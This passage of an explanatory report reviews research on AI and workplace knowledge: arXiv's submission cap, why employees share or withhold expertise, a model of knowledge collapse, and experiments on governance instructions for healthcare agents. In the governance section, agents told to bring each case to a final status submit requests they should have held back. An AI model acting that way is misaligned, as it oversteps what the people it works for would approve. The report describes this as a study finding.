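The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, ran short of capacity to moderate submissions in 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause problems. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited every submitter to two new papers a month while it improves its moderation.

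Submissions to the preprint server rose despite the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and a per-person cap doesn't limit how many people submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on moderators' time. She also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit.

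A cap limits reviewers' work, but it applies equally to important and trivial papers. arXiv can't easily tell in advance which papers will matter. The retailer can do better because it knows how many customers read each article. It could accept every draft about refunds and only a few a month about stockroom layout.

### Why employees share or withhold what they know

An agent can only write up what people tell it. Employees left much of what they know unshared long before AI, usually without meaning to hide it. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing tacit knowledge, attributes most of the problem to structure. Employees don't know who could use their knowledge, and nothing prompts them to pass it on. An agent could help with both problems by, for example, asking an employee about an unusual refund just after she has settled it.

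But employees may also hesitate to share their expertise if they think an agent will replace them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. Workers withheld expertise out of concern for their careers when the researchers made them aware that workplace surveillance data could train AI to replicate that expertise.

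*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether professionals would let an organization reuse a skill built from their own work. The 61 participants, who worked in sales, marketing, management and human resources, each completed a simulated task from their own field. In one task, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked that nobody file the complaint. Software then turned each participant's answers, reasoning and conversations into a reusable skill, which the participant could correct before deciding whether to allow its reuse.

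| Who would reuse the material | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Human professionals | 30 of 31 |
| AI systems | 23 of 30 |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but it would have missed the usual threshold if one more person had agreed to reuse by AI. Participants were also paid volunteers with no job at stake, so employees who fear for their jobs might refuse more often. Still, three-quarters agreed to reuse by AI, so companies shouldn't assume that employees will refuse. Participants expected to share more if they received credit and kept some control over how others used their knowledge.

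In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) follow a support worker's correction through a company's systems. The worker replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction, turns it into an example answer, and later uses it to train an assistant and its successor. The example answer is easy to find and delete, but nobody can reliably remove one worker's contribution from a trained model. A worker who leaves loses access to both the answer and the model. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed what when the contribution is made, keeping transferable know-how separate from confidential material, and agreeing on an exit procedure.

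They also describe a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers supplied much of the assistant's knowledge, but a company that rewards only output gives them little reason to keep supplying it.

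One answer is to pay experts for their advice. Under the invented numbers above, with *L* = $500, repairs and undetected errors cost the retailer an average of $212*p* per item, where *p* is the agent's error rate. Advice that cut the error rate from 4% to 3% would save $2.12 per item, or about $10,000 a year on 4,800 changes. The retailer could pay the expert most of that and still save money.

Another answer is to give workers ownership of their data, the policy that participants in Cullen and colleagues' survey preferred. In the paper's model, individual ownership stops people from withholding knowledge. But each worker who sells their data strengthens the employer's bargaining position against the others, so all may end up worse off. Collective ownership could avoid this by letting workers bargain together.

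Giving employees credit may be a cheaper way to encourage them to share their knowledge. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen) describes a trial at a large consulting firm, running from July 2026 to July 2027, in which employees can train AI agents on what they know. The firm gives a randomly chosen half of them recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities for doing so.

### Could reliance on AI reduce new knowledge?

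Even people who are happy to share may learn less once an agent answers their questions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what this could do to a whole society. Their main assumptions are:

- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as knowledge of the particular case. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
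- People who work on their own cases also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they get no reward for that part.
- AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it.

As AI advice improves, people put less effort into their own cases and so contribute less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, effort becomes less rewarding, and people cut back further.

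Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is small, the two quantities that matter are:

Effort needed to maintain the stock ∝ *X*²

Effort people choose to make ∝ *X*^(ε/2)

If a small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. The threshold between recovery and decline is ε = 4.

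Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above it, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and once AI passes a certain accuracy, every society does. As AI becomes more accurate, long-run welfare can rise at first but eventually falls. Better pooling of human knowledge always helps. The MIT Stone Center's summary recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

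Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, take the risk seriously but raise five objections:

- The line between general and case-specific knowledge may not be so sharp.
- AI may be able to produce general knowledge.
- The paper doesn't measure ε, although the result depends on it.
- People have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies.
- Deliberately making AI less accurate is politically unrealistic.

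Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next one arrives, so nobody is left to teach the young. Robbins argues that including older people who could teach them would change the main results.

The original paper partly answers the second of the five objections. In an extension where AI also generates new general knowledge, a collapse leaves a small stock of that knowledge instead of none, provided that AI can't fully replace human effort. The missing value of ε is a bigger problem, because nobody can tell which side of the threshold a real society is on without it.

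The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. That would be a loss to the public but not necessarily to the programmers' employers.

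A company is also in a better position than the society in the model, because one employer benefits from everything its staff share and can pay them to share it. The retailer could give Penney an hour to write up a difficult dispute, even if she gains nothing from the article. It could also require new staff to settle some disputes without the agent. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that professional training standards keep effort from falling too far.

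*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying spreads through a population without making it better off, because copiers don't notice when the world has changed. It describes a model in which people escape the paradox if they relearn a subject themselves whenever copying the AI fails. Staff who find that KB-214 doesn't fit a case therefore need time to work out the right answer and report it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes it worse in at least one respect. This result is also theoretical, but it gives the retailer a reason to be cautious about merging every department's knowledge store into one.

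### Does governance pay?

*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tests whether written governance instructions make agents better at their work. The experiment used 75 simulated healthcare tasks in which an agent handles a case with access to 20 apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In a third of the tasks, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In another third, it decides such requests for the insurer, and in the rest it coordinates a patient's care. An agent succeeds only if the final records pass every required check.

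They tested the same agent without governance instructions, with a general procedure of about 5,200 characters, and with both that procedure and a checklist for the particular case. The checklist specified what a complete answer must contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on the first attempt.

| Task | No instructions | General procedure | With case checklist |
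|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting approval | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Deciding requests | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Coordinating care | 40% | 56% | 40% |

The last row is weak evidence because the runs used different versions of the simulated patient. The samples are also small. With 25 tasks, the 68% could reflect a true rate from 48% to 83%. Johnson and Naimi also report 84% for requesting approval, but that figure comes from selecting among five attempts and requires paying for five runs.

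The researchers refined the checklists using failures on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. When they removed the case-specific facts but kept the general advice, the success rate for requesting approval was 48%. Just over half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on those facts.

Longer instructions didn't help every model. With Qwen3.6, a much smaller open model, the general procedure lowered successes from 2 in 20 to 1 in 20, while a single sentence telling the agent to confirm that each change had been saved raised them to 4 in 20. These differences aren't statistically significant, but Johnson and Naimi suggest that long instructions take up capacity that a weak model needs for the task. Among stronger models, the procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at requesting approval from 12% to 32% but lowered its scores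 at deciding requests. The procedure made little difference to GPT-5.6-sol.

The instructions could also cause errors. The procedure told agents to bring each case to its correct final status, which seems to have encouraged them to submit requests they should have held back. On one task, the agent went from complete failure to complete success after Johnson and Naimi rewrote that part of the procedure to count refusing or escalating as finishing the job. The retailer should tell its agent that "no change needed" is an acceptable result.

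This is decent evidence for giving a strong model a checklist specific to the item, and Zhao and Lin's experiment with office tasks also supports doing so. But Johnson and Naimi tested only instructions, not human approval, enforced permissions or audit records, and they measured success, not cost. So their results can't show whether Penney's reviews are worth $8 each.

The customer support study provides field evidence on productivity, but its assistant worked differently from an agent that publishes articles. It suggested replies to staff who were already talking to the customer and could ignore a bad one, so checking took little extra time. An agent that publishes articles has no one already in a position to check its work. Experts may also gain less than novices. Johnson and Naimi cite a 2025 controlled study in which experienced developers working on mature software were about 19% slower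 with AI assistance, though today's tools are much better.

The savings reported for Cyber Sierra's questionnaires are a vendor's own figure, and those for Yahoo's knowledge units are users' estimates. A buyer should check whether such figures include the time people spend reviewing. If the retailer's agent saved 100 hours of writing a month, and Penney and her colleagues spent ten minutes reviewing each of its 400 changes, review would take about 67 of those hours.
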